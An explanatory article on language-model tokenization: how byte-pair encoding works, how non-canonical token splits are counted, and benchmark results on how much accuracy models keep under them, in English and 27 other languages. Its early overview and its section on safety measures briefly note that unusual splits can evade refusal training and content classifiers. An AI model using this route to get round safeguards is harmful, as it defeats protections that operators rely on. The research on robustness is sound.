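# How language models cope with unusual tokenization and misspelled text

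## One text, many possible token sequences

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next piece of a text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which gives each one a number, its token ID. The network receives only these IDs. The word "hugs" may reach it as one, two or four IDs, and the IDs carry no information about how the tokens are spelled.

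A tokenizer splits a given text into the same tokens every time, and developers train models almost entirely on that one split, although the same vocabulary permits many others. Experiments show that models often understand text split in these other ways, as they often understand misspelled text. This ability is weaker in many languages than in English. A model may also understand a request split in an unusual way but not refuse it, even though it would refuse the same request split in the usual way.

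### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller units. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and looked up rarer words in a dictionary, which worked badly for names, inflected forms and compounds. A system with smaller units can build a rare word from them, such as the German *Sonnensystem* (solar system) from *Sonne* and *System*. *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (Singh, Mody and colleagues, July 2026) still listed BPE among the most frequently used tokenizers, alongside WordPiece and UnigramLM.

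BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u.

1. The pair u+g occurs in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", 20 times in all. The next most frequent pair, p+u, occurs 17 times. BPE merges u+g and adds "ug" to the vocabulary.
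2. With "ug" now a single unit, the counts change. The pair u+n leads with 16 occurrences, just ahead of h+ug with 15, so "un" joins the vocabulary.
3. The pair h+ug now leads with 15, and "hug" joins the vocabulary.

The process continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges for one segmentation of their German text.

To split a new word into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug" starts as b+u+g and becomes b+ug, while "unhug" becomes un+hug. The letter m never occurred in the corpus, so a tokenizer of this simple kind replaces the m in "mug" with an "unknown" marker. Many models avoid this problem with byte-level BPE. Computers store text as bytes, and there are only 256 different bytes, so a vocabulary that starts with all of them can represent any text.

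The list of merges and its order are fixed once the vocabulary is complete, so replaying the merges on the same string always yields the same tokens. When two pairs tie for the highest count, different programs may settle the tie differently, but this affects only the vocabulary they build, not how a finished tokenizer applies it. BPE tokens also do not normally cross the spaces between words. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a word between spaces therefore gets the same tokens wherever it occurs.

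### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

The canonical tokenization of a text is the one token sequence that the model's own tokenizer produces for it. A non-canonical tokenization is any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells exactly the same text. In symbols, let *V* be the vocabulary and *x* the text. The set of all tokenizations of *x* is

T(*x*) = { (t₁, …, tₖ) : every tᵢ is in *V*, and t₁t₂…tₖ = *x* }.

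One member of this set is canonical and the rest are not.

A word can have several tokenizations because BPE keeps the intermediate tokens it creates. The three merges above turn "hugs" into hug+s, but "ug" and the single letters remain in the vocabulary, so h+ug+s and h+u+g+s also spell the word. The split hu+gs is not a valid tokenization because neither piece is in the vocabulary. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) give the longer example of "revolution", which might canonically be one token but could also be split into re+v+ol+ution or ten single letters.

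Retokenization means giving a model a non-canonical tokenization of a text in place of the canonical one. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, give the example of "probable", which a model normally receives as one token but can also receive as prob+able. Retokenization adds no tokens to the vocabulary and leaves the bytes of the prompt unchanged.

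### Counting the possibilities

A short calculation gives the number of tokenizations of a word. Take the vocabulary {c, a, t, ca, at, cat} and the word "cat". Let N(*j*) be the number of ways to tokenize the word's first *j* letters, with N(0) = 1 because there is one way to tokenize nothing. Removing the last token from any tokenization leaves a tokenization of a shorter beginning of the word. So N(*j*) is the sum of N(*i*) over every earlier position *i* for which the letters from *i*+1 to *j* form a token.

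- N(1) = 1. The only option is "c".
- N(2) = 2. Either "a" follows the one tokenization of "c", or "ca" stands alone.
- N(3) = 4. The last token may be "t", after either of the two tokenizations of "ca"; or "at", after "c"; or the whole word "cat". That makes 2 + 1 + 1.

The word "cat" can be tokenized in four ways: c+a+t, ca+t, c+at and cat. Without "at" in the vocabulary, there would be three. A program can count tokenizations without listing them by using dynamic programming, which builds each count from stored earlier ones.

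Zheng and colleagues run the same calculation from the other end of the word and use the counts to sample uniformly from all possible tokenizations. At each step, the program picks the next token with probability proportional to the number of ways to tokenize the rest of the word. For "cat", there are two ways after "c" and one way after either "ca" or "cat", so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. After "c", the program picks "a" or "at" with equal probability. Each of the four tokenizations therefore has a probability of 1/4.

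A word of *n* characters has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, because it has *n* − 1 gaps between characters and a tokenization either cuts at each gap or does not. Singh and colleagues derive the same figure by adding up the ways to split a word into one piece, two pieces and so on, which for "table" gives 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 16. A word reaches this maximum only when every substring of it is a token, as with "cat" above (2² = 4). Real vocabularies lack many of the substrings of long words, so the true number is usually lower. It still grows very fast over a sentence, because the counts for separate words multiply. A sentence of ten words with eight valid tokenizations each has 8¹⁰ tokenizations, more than a billion.

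### Distance from the canonical cut

Some of these alternatives differ from the canonical tokenization by one extra cut and others by dozens. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measure the distance by depth, the number of tokens that a tokenization has beyond the canonical one:

d(**t**) = |**t**| − |**t**_c|,

where |**t**| is the length of the tokenization and |**t**_c| the length of the canonical one. If "revolution" is canonically a single token, re+v+ol+ution has depth 3 and the ten letters have depth 9. Depth does not register every difference. If the canonical tokens of "HAVING" are HAV+ING, then H+AVING is non-canonical and has depth 0.

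Character-level tokenization makes every character its own token. This is the finest possible split for plain English text, but a byte-level vocabulary may be able to split characters in other scripts further. A Chinese character, for example, usually takes three bytes.

Random tokenization is a looser term, and experiments sample from different sets. Zheng and colleagues choose uniformly among tokenizations finer than the canonical one, meaning those that only add cuts inside canonical tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, choose uniformly among all tokenizations, so their sample could include H+AVING, while Zheng and colleagues' could not. A few tokenizations have fewer tokens than the canonical one, but Ghosh and Jyothi find them rare enough to treat the canonical length as the practical minimum.

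A uniform draw disturbs the tokenization fairly heavily. When every substring is a token, it cuts each gap between letters with probability one half, so "table" becomes three tokens on average. Researchers who want finer control use other procedures. BPE-dropout replays the merges but skips each one with a set probability; if it skips the last merge of the example above, "hugs" becomes h+ug+s. StochasTok picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller ones and repeats. Steger and colleagues found that StochasTok is more likely to produce some tokenizations than others with the same number of cuts, and cannot produce certain ones at all, so results from different procedures are not strictly comparable.

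Depth compares two tokenizations of the same text, while fragmentation is the average number of tokens per word in a single tokenization. Fragmentation varies a good deal between languages even under canonical tokenization.

### Retokenization and typos

A typo also changes the tokens a model receives, but it does so by changing the characters. The tokenizer then splits the new string in the canonical way. If someone types "hgus" for "hugs", the string contains neither u+g nor u+n, so none of the three merges applies and the tokenizer returns four single letters.

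| Tokens the model receives | Text they spell | Canonical for that text? |
|---|---|---|
| hug + s | hugs | yes |
| h + u + g + s | hugs | no |
| h + g + u + s | hgus | yes |

The lower two rows contain the same four tokens in a different order. Both may be equally unfamiliar to the network, but they need different repairs. Joining h+u+g+s gives back "hugs" exactly, so retokenization loses no information about the text. A program can undo it by turning the tokens back into text and tokenizing that text canonically before passing it to the model. This re-encoding doesn't help with "hgus", whose tokens are already canonical. Whether the writer meant "hugs" or "gush" can only be guessed from context.

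A typo often splits a word into more tokens, because BPE merges frequent letter sequences and a misspelling breaks them up. But some typos change the meaning without changing the number of tokens, as when "bun" typed for "pun" gives b+un instead of p+un.

The two disturbances also stand differently to what a model has met in training. Ordinary web text contains misspellings, and the tokenizer cuts them canonically like everything else, so a model has seen many typos in the form in which it will meet them again. It has seen almost no correctly spelled words in non-canonical pieces. Wolf and colleagues express this with probabilities. A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences, and the probability of a text is the sum over all its tokenizations:

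P(*x*) = Σ P(**t**), over every **t** in T(*x*).

Trained models put nearly all of a text's probability on its canonical token sequence. Retokenizing a likely text therefore produces a very unlikely token sequence, even though the text hasn't changed. A typo makes the text less likely, but the new text is still tokenized in the usual way.

Retokenization gives experimenters a cleaner test than paraphrases or typos, which may change a question's meaning or difficulty. It changes only how the text is split into tokens, so any resulting change in a model's answer must come from the split. Jain and colleagues compare retokenization with typos on the same programming problems. In one condition they retokenize the prompt, and in the other they add typos and use the canonical tokenization.

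### Where non-canonical input comes from

A person who types into a chat window cannot submit a non-canonical tokenization, because the service receives characters and runs its own tokenizer on them. According to LMSYS (2026), an organisation that develops software for running models, many such programs accept a list of messages and tokenize the text again on every call. The model then receives the canonical tokenization, even if the text was tokenized differently before.

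Other interfaces accept token IDs directly. OpenAI's older completions interface took prompts either as text or as arrays of tokens. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, describes the same option on its *POST /completions* reference page. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run it on any sequence of IDs, and most retokenization experiments work this way.

Non-canonical input can also arise unintentionally when developers change a vocabulary after training. Ghosh and Jyothi mention two common reasons for doing so: pruning, which removes little-used tokens, and replacing the tokenizer to serve a new language or subject. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a pruning method that removes only "leaf" tokens, which are those never merged into a longer token. In the small vocabulary above, "hug" is a leaf and "ug" is not. Once "hug" is removed, the tokenizer's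 standard output for "hugs" is h+ug+s. The model learned the word as hug+s, so it has to handle an unfamiliar split unless the developers train it further.

Models sometimes write non-canonical tokens themselves. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the developers of the model-running software vLLM, gives the example of "HAVING". A model may generate the word as H+AVING, while the tokenizer splits the finished text into HAV+ING. This causes trouble in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own outputs score. If the software stores only the text and tokenizes it again, it trains the model on tokens the model never produced. vLLM therefore added an option that returns the exact token IDs along with the text.

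Even when users can submit only text, a non-canonical token sequence can arise where the prompt meets the answer. If a prompt stops partway through "hugs", at "hu", the tokenizer returns h+u, and the model has to continue with g and s to complete the word. The joined sequence is not canonical, although h+u was canonical for the prompt alone. Zheng and colleagues call this the partial token problem and treat it separately because it concerns what a model writes, not what it can understand.

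### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token ID with a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises the vectors step by step. OLMo-2-7B, an open model used in many retokenization experiments, has 32 layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence: at every position it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, and gathers information from them in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

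**h** ← **h** + attention output, then **h** ← **h** + MLP output.

The residual stream is the running total at a position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its value at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. When "hugs" is split into h+ug+s, the position of "h" can't draw on the later letters, and only the position of "s" has access to the whole word. This limits where the model can perform detokenization, which means recombining the fragments into one representation of the word.

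Researchers study such processes mainly with probes and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers disable a component, such as part of the attention in one layer, and measure how the output changes. This is called ablation.

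### Stages of training and safety measures

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, in the same style, and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

Further training turns a pretrained model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests. Jain and colleagues list three stages for OLMo-2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the model on example requests with good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. OLMo-2's developers released the model at each stage, so researchers can test when an ability appears.

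Refusal training happens in this later phase. Developers train the model to decline examples of harmful requests, which also reach it in canonical tokens. Many services add a safety classifier, or content filter, which is a separate model that judges whether a prompt or an answer is harmful and can block it. The classifier has its own training data and often a different tokenizer, so a disturbance that barely affects the main model may greatly affect the classifier, or vice versa.

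## How much accuracy survives when English text is split differently

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions split into either canonical or non-canonical tokens. The best model kept more than 90% of its accuracy even when every character was a separate token. The weakest kept 62%, part of which came from guessing. On a few tasks, a different split raised accuracy, in one case from 36.5% to 70.2%.

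### Three models on twenty benchmarks

The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, all released in 2024. With seven or eight billion parameters, they are small by current standards. Base models, by contrast, tend to produce garbled text when their input is split in unusual ways.

Eleven of the benchmarks are multiple choice, including ARC (school science questions, split into Easy and Challenge sets), MMLU (questions on a wide range of subjects) and COPA (questions about cause and effect). The other nine, including GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and TriviaQA (general knowledge questions), require the model to write its own answer.

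Each model answered under canonical tokenization, under a random tokenization finer than the canonical one, and under character-level tokenization. None of them received any extra training for the task. Zheng and colleagues summarize the results as retention, which is accuracy on altered input divided by accuracy on canonical input:

R = *a*′ / *a*.

Qwen, for example, scored 86.4% on ARC-Challenge with canonical tokens and 84.6% with random ones, so its retention was 84.6 / 86.4, or 98%. The averages below give each benchmark equal weight.

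| Model | Split | All 20 | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | random | 93.4% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | characters | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 87.7% | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | characters | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | random | 73.1% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | characters | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

The order is the same on GSM8K. Qwen fell from 87.3% to 81.2% with random splits and to 78.8% with single characters. Llama fell from 82.0% to 70.3% and 66.0%, and OLMo from 73.9% to 50.8% and 38.1%.

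Results for a single model also varied considerably between benchmarks. Character-level input did not lower Qwen's score on DROP, a test of reasoning about a given passage, but lowered it by 26.6 points on Winograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Some of the smallest differences are probably noise. The MMLU test used 500 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points.

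The models that kept the most accuracy were also the most accurate to begin with, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models are generally more robust. Three models are a small sample, but Jain and colleagues found the same tendency in other model families.

The size of the loss also depends on the test conditions. Steger and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples before each question and randomly split only the question. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 84.6% on COPA and from 81.4% to 79.5% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' Llama model lost 9.6 and 12.6 points on the same two benchmarks. The solved examples, with their standard tokenization, may have helped, although other differences between the two set-ups could also explain the gap.

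### Correcting for guesses

Retention includes correct answers that were lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that understood nothing of the differently split text could still get about 25% right by guessing. If it had scored 75% on canonical input, its retention would be about 33% rather than zero.

A standard correction assumes that the model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with probability *c* of being right. Its accuracy is then

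*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The surviving share of what the model knew is

*k*′ / *k* = (*a*′ − *c*) / (*a* − *c*).

This is the same ratio as retention, but with the chance level subtracted from both scores.

Random splits lowered OLMo-2's score on ARC-Challenge from 77.0% to 39.6%, a retention of 51%. Its margin above the 25% chance level fell from 52.0 points to 14.6, so only 28% of the margin survived. The share of questions it could answer without guessing, *k*, fell from 69% to 19%.

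MMLU, OpenbookQA, HellaSwag and the two parts of ARC have four options per question. Applying the correction to Zheng and colleagues' scores on these five benchmarks gives the following averages.

| Model | Split | Retention | Share of margin above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | random | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | characters | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 83% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | characters | 71% | 56% |
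| OLMo-2-7B | random | 60% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-7B | characters | 45% | 15% |

Correcting for guessing makes little difference for Qwen but a large one for OLMo. With single characters as input, OLMo scored 28.2% on HellaSwag, barely better than guessing. Its overall retention of 62.0% therefore overstates how much accuracy it kept. The correction also widens the gap between the models, because correct guesses make up a larger share of a low score than of a high one.

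Even Qwen came close to chance on Winograd, where random splits lowered its accuracy from 72.4% to 55.6%. Each question has two options, so chance is 50%. Qwen kept 77% of its original accuracy but only a quarter of its margin above chance.

The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option. A real model may favour wrong options or reply with something that isn't an option, and either can push its score below chance. On Winogrande, a larger and harder set of two-option pronoun questions, Qwen scored 46.0% with canonical tokens and 41.4% with random splits. The 90% retention is meaningless here because Qwen's score was already below chance with canonical tokens.

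### Free-form answers and multiple choice

All three models had higher retention on free-form questions than on multiple choice. Guessing inflates multiple-choice retention, so correcting for it would make the difference larger.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model's own output helps. Models write in canonical tokens even when the prompt is non-canonical, so in a long answer the model can draw on a growing stretch of normally tokenized text. On the multiple-choice questions, the model had to return only the answer, without reasoning, so it had to choose an option immediately after reading the unfamiliar tokens.

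The individual scores support this only loosely. OLMo's retention under random splits was 96% on AlpacaEval, where answers tend to be long, and 49% on JeopardyQA, where a few words are enough. But it was 93% on DROP, where the answer is often a name or a number, and 69% on GSM8K, where models usually write out several steps. (On AlpacaEval, a second model judges responses against those given to the canonical prompt, so the canonical score is 50% by construction.)

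The free-form and multiple-choice benchmarks also contain different questions, so subject matter could explain the advantage of free-form answers. A cleaner test would put the same questions in both formats. Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite across 27 languages, with short-answer tasks more sensitive than multiple choice, so the advantage may not be general.

### Finer splits cost more

For every model, character-level input lowered average retention more than random splits did. Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout to test whether accuracy falls steadily between these points. They varied the probability of skipping a merge from 0.1 to 0.9, with higher values producing shorter tokens.

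They measured the result by its length ratio, the number of tokens divided by the canonical number. If hug+s is canonical, h+u+g+s has a length ratio of 2. The ratio is related to depth *d* by

length ratio = 1 + *d* / |**t**_c|,

where |**t**_c| is again the canonical length. Two extra tokens double the length of "hugs" but hardly change the ratio for a long paragraph. This makes the ratio better suited to comparing prompts of different lengths.

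Retention generally fell as the ratio rose. Zheng and colleagues tested the trend with Kendall's tau, a statistic based on how many pairs of results have lower retention for the longer tokenization. The p-value was 0.003, meaning that a correlation this strong would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if length had no effect. Ghosh and Jyothi saw the same general decline in their tests, where English was comparatively stable.

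### Tasks that another split improves

A model has no direct access to the letters inside a canonical token, which makes questions about spelling harder. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected a different split to help, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them. The first three tasks used character-level tokenization, and the fourth grouped digits differently.

| Task | Canonical | Other split |
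|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The letter-counting task had 1,001 questions like "how many r's in strawberry". The acronym task used 3,594 random five-letter strings, such as "isman", and for each one the model had to produce five words with those initials.

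The code task, which is closer to practical use, had 4,800 questions in six programming languages. For each question, the model saw a piece of code and four descriptions, three of them taken from other programs. The gain of 14.3 points is surprising because a program's purpose does not obviously depend on how its parts are spelled. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling cues, but they did not test this explanation for code.

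These gains don't extend to every question about letters. Character-level input lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, which tests the manipulation of characters, words and sentences. Splitting everything into letters may hurt on the exercises that involve whole words or sentences.

Random splits can also hurt accuracy on spelling questions. Steger and colleagues used a word game with questions such as which of four words has the most t's or which is the shortest. Randomly splitting the question lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 83.9% to 70.3%. A random split exposes only some of the letters. For example, "carry" might become ca+r+r+y and "differ" might become di+ffer.

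### Grouping digits from the right

The largest gain was in arithmetic. Llama-3.1's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100+000+0. Commas group digits from the right, as in 1,000,000. When Zheng and colleagues split the numbers from the right instead, without adding commas, accuracy nearly doubled.

One of their problems is 8492079913 + 4877278482, which equals 13369358395. Grouped from the right, the tokens line up like this:

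| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| Second number | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
| Sum | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

Each column can be added separately, with at most a 1 to carry:

1. 913 + 482 = 1395. Write 395 and carry 1.
2. 079 + 278 + 1 = 358. Nothing to carry.
3. 492 + 877 = 1369. Write 369 and carry 1.
4. 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

Grouped from the left, the same problem looks like this:

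| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
| Second number | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| Sum | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |

The sum has one more digit than the numbers above it, which shifts every group. The first column adds up to 849 + 487 = 1336, but the first token of the answer holds only 133. The remaining 6 becomes the first digit of the next token, 693, whose other two digits come from the second column. Each later group combines digits from two columns in the same way.

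Zheng and colleagues took the idea from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), which tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models also grouped digits from the left. Because their interface accepted only text, Singh and Strouse inserted commas to force grouping from the right. This is not strictly retokenization, because it changes the text. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

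Two control experiments point to the grouping itself as the cause:

- The commas might have helped by making the numbers look more familiar. But spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well.
- The extra tokens might have given the model more computation to work with. But separators placed from the left, which added the same number of tokens to the prompt, did not help.

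The errors also fit the misalignment in the second table. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, but left grouping reduced its accuracy to 8.25% when the sum was longer. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the example above, the fourth digit is the 6, which falls in the next token.

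Zheng and colleagues controlled only the question's tokens, and the model generated the answer's tokens. An experiment by Singh and Strouse suggests that the grouping of digits in the question matters, apart from their grouping in the answer. When GPT-3.5 received numbers with digits grouped from the left, prompting it to group the answer's digits from the right helped less than also having it first repeat the problem with that grouping.

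### The effect of a single split

A benchmark average combines splits that do very different amounts of damage. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because an answer is either right or wrong. Wolf and colleagues used a more sensitive one, the probability that a model gives to a fixed continuation of a text. For a tokenization **t** of the text and a continuation *y*, they compute

L(**t**) = −ln P(*y* | **t**).

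A higher value means the model assigns the continuation a lower probability. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. An increase of one nat divides the probability by *e*, about 2.72, and an increase of 0.69 nats halves it.

The smallest retokenization that adds a token splits one canonical token into two shorter ones. Wolf and colleagues tested all 526 such splits in 20 sentences they had constructed, using the base model OLMo-2-7B. The median change in surprisal was +0.11 nats, which lowers a probability of 20% to about 18%. In 39.2% of cases, the split made the continuation easier to predict.

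A few splits did far more damage. The worst was splitting "river" into riv+er in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", which added 4.02 nats. That divides the probability of the continuation by about 56, so a probability of 20% would fall below 0.4%. Among the splits that made prediction harder, the most harmful tenth caused a third of the total increase.

Wolf and colleagues could not predict well which splits would be harmful. Seven features, including how common the token was, how long it was and where the cut fell, explained 21% of the variation in the change when combined with sentence identity. Sentence identity alone explained 18%. Ordinary prose from Wikipedia gave results close to those for the constructed sentences. Python code was more sensitive, with a median change of +0.29 nats.

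They then applied up to 20 successive splits to each of 16 sentences, using 50 random sequences of splits per sentence. The continuation became harder to predict in every sentence as the splits accumulated, in line with the benchmark results for finer splits, but the rate varied widely between sentences. In nine sentences, each further split tended to do more damage than the last, in four it tended to do less, and in three there was no clear trend. A rise common to all sentences accounted for 36% of the variation, differences between sentences for 43%, and the particular sequence of splits for 21%.

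These measurements come from a base model predicting text, so they don't translate directly into benchmark points for an instruction-tuned model. Jain and colleagues found similar unevenness in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, using 150 random retokenizations of each prompt. The model always output its most probable next token, so any difference between runs on the same problem came from how the prompt was split.

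Retokenized prompts failed more often on average than canonical ones, but they failed less often on some problems, and a few problems were solved only with a retokenized prompt. Some of the apparent benefit of retokenization may come from a difference in how output tokens were chosen. For the canonical prompt, Jain and colleagues drew each next token at random according to its probability, because always choosing the most probable one would have produced the same program every time.

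## Why the tolerance is weaker in many other languages

The English results do not carry over to every language. Ghosh and Jyothi ran similar tests in 27 languages. The three models they tested lost an average of 10% to 24% of their accuracy under random splits and 16% to 41% under character-level splits. Losses tended to be larger in languages where the tokenizer already cuts ordinary text into many pieces. These languages often also have less training data, and the study does not separate the two causes.

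### The 27-language experiment

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Of the six tasks, MGSM (grade-school math problems) and MLQA (finding the answer to a question in a passage) require a short written answer. The other four are multiple choice with four options: Belebele (reading comprehension) and multilingual versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU.

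Ghosh and Jyothi retokenized everything except the system prompt, including the instructions and the answer options. For the random condition, they averaged over five random tokenizations of each text. They report the relative drop in accuracy, 1 − R, where R is retention.

| Model | Canonical accuracy | Drop, random splits | Drop, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
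| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice the 12% and 21% that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English, although the benchmarks differ. Llama also lost more than twice as much as Qwen, although the two models were almost equally accurate with canonical tokenization.

### Contrasts between languages

Non-canonical input is usually longer, and the extra length might cause the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this on the multilingual ARC questions by using only tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length. The model they tested must be Qwen3-8B, because the canonical scores in this test average 78.275%, exactly that model's score in the main results. These are some of its scores for tokenizations of equal or slightly greater length.

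| Language | Canonical | Non-canonical, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% |

Qwen answered Hungarian questions almost as well as French ones under canonical tokenization. Under non-canonical tokenization, its score fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian but did not fall in French. A weak grasp of the language therefore can't fully explain the weaker tolerance.

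Averaged over all 24 languages in the test, the loss from tokenizations of nearly canonical length was 2.8 points, less than half the 6.5-point loss from unrestricted random splits. Ghosh and Jyothi nonetheless conclude that the losses largely persist at equal length. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because a tokenization of nearly canonical length probably also keeps more of the canonical tokens.

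As the splits became finer, Qwen's accuracy stayed fairly stable in English, French, Portuguese and Russian, but fell further in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma's accuracy fell severely in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque, and Llama's fell substantially even in German and French. Ghosh and Jyothi link robustness to how well the training data represent a language. That explanation fits Basque better than Dutch or Swedish, which are common on the web.

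Ghosh and Jyothi also tested the models' internal representations, using the final hidden state of a sentence's last token to search for the sentence's translation in another language. Non-canonical tokenization made the search less accurate for all three models. The largest losses were in major European languages, where accuracy had been highest, and in Thai. Character-level splits affected Chinese, Japanese and Korean less. This agrees with a small test by Zheng and colleagues, in which character-level input lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 77.8% to 74.2% on a Chinese version of MMLU and from 78.8% to 76.8% on Chinese math problems. Many Chinese words have only one or two characters, so splitting them into characters changes their tokenization less.

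### The nine excluded languages

Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main comparison: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's canonical tokenization of these languages is close to one token per character, which leaves little to split. A Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid tokenizations under Qwen's tokenizer, a figure that evidently excludes splitting characters into bytes, and about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. Llama does not officially support any of the nine.

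Part of the reason lies in a step that comes before BPE, as Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, explain:

1. A pattern cuts the text into word-like chunks, and BPE can merge tokens only within a chunk.
2. The pattern from GPT-2, which many later tokenizers inherited in some form, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters.
3. In Nepali and many other South Asian languages, writers attach most vowels to a consonant as signs. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, classes these signs as marks, not letters.
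4. The pattern therefore cuts the word at every vowel sign. The Nepali word *nepālī* has six characters, three of them marks, and becomes six chunks.

Each chunk becomes at least one token, so Nepali needs at least 4.67 tokens per word under GPT-2's pattern, compared with 1.14 if the pattern accepts marks as part of a word. More training data can't lower this minimum. When Regmi and colleagues raised the share of Nepali in a tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%, tokens per word changed by only 1.7%, compared with 33.9% under the pattern that accepts marks.

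Qwen3 splits text with a letters-only pattern, while the later Qwen3.5 also accepts marks. But the pattern does not fully explain Qwen's short tokens. Qwen's version lets a mark join the letter after it, which lowers the minimum number of tokens. Llama-3 has a similar pattern and needs 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, while Qwen2.5 needs 6.57. Qwen's vocabulary probably also has few longer tokens for these scripts. That would also explain the short tokens in Armenian, whose vowels are ordinary letters that the pattern does not split.

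An appendix gives ARC results for seven of the nine languages. It omits Armenian because many sentences have only one tokenization under Qwen's tokenizer, and it omits Marathi without giving a reason. The averages over the seven are:

| Model | Canonical | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.9% | 46.3% | 40.9% |

In these languages, random and character-level splits are nearly identical for Qwen, and so are its scores on them. Gemma lost more. In Bengali, its score fell from 65.6% to 53.8% with random splits and 47.0% with character-level splits. Qwen lost only about four points, but that is 19% of its margin above the 25% chance level, compared with 12% for random splits in the main ARC results.

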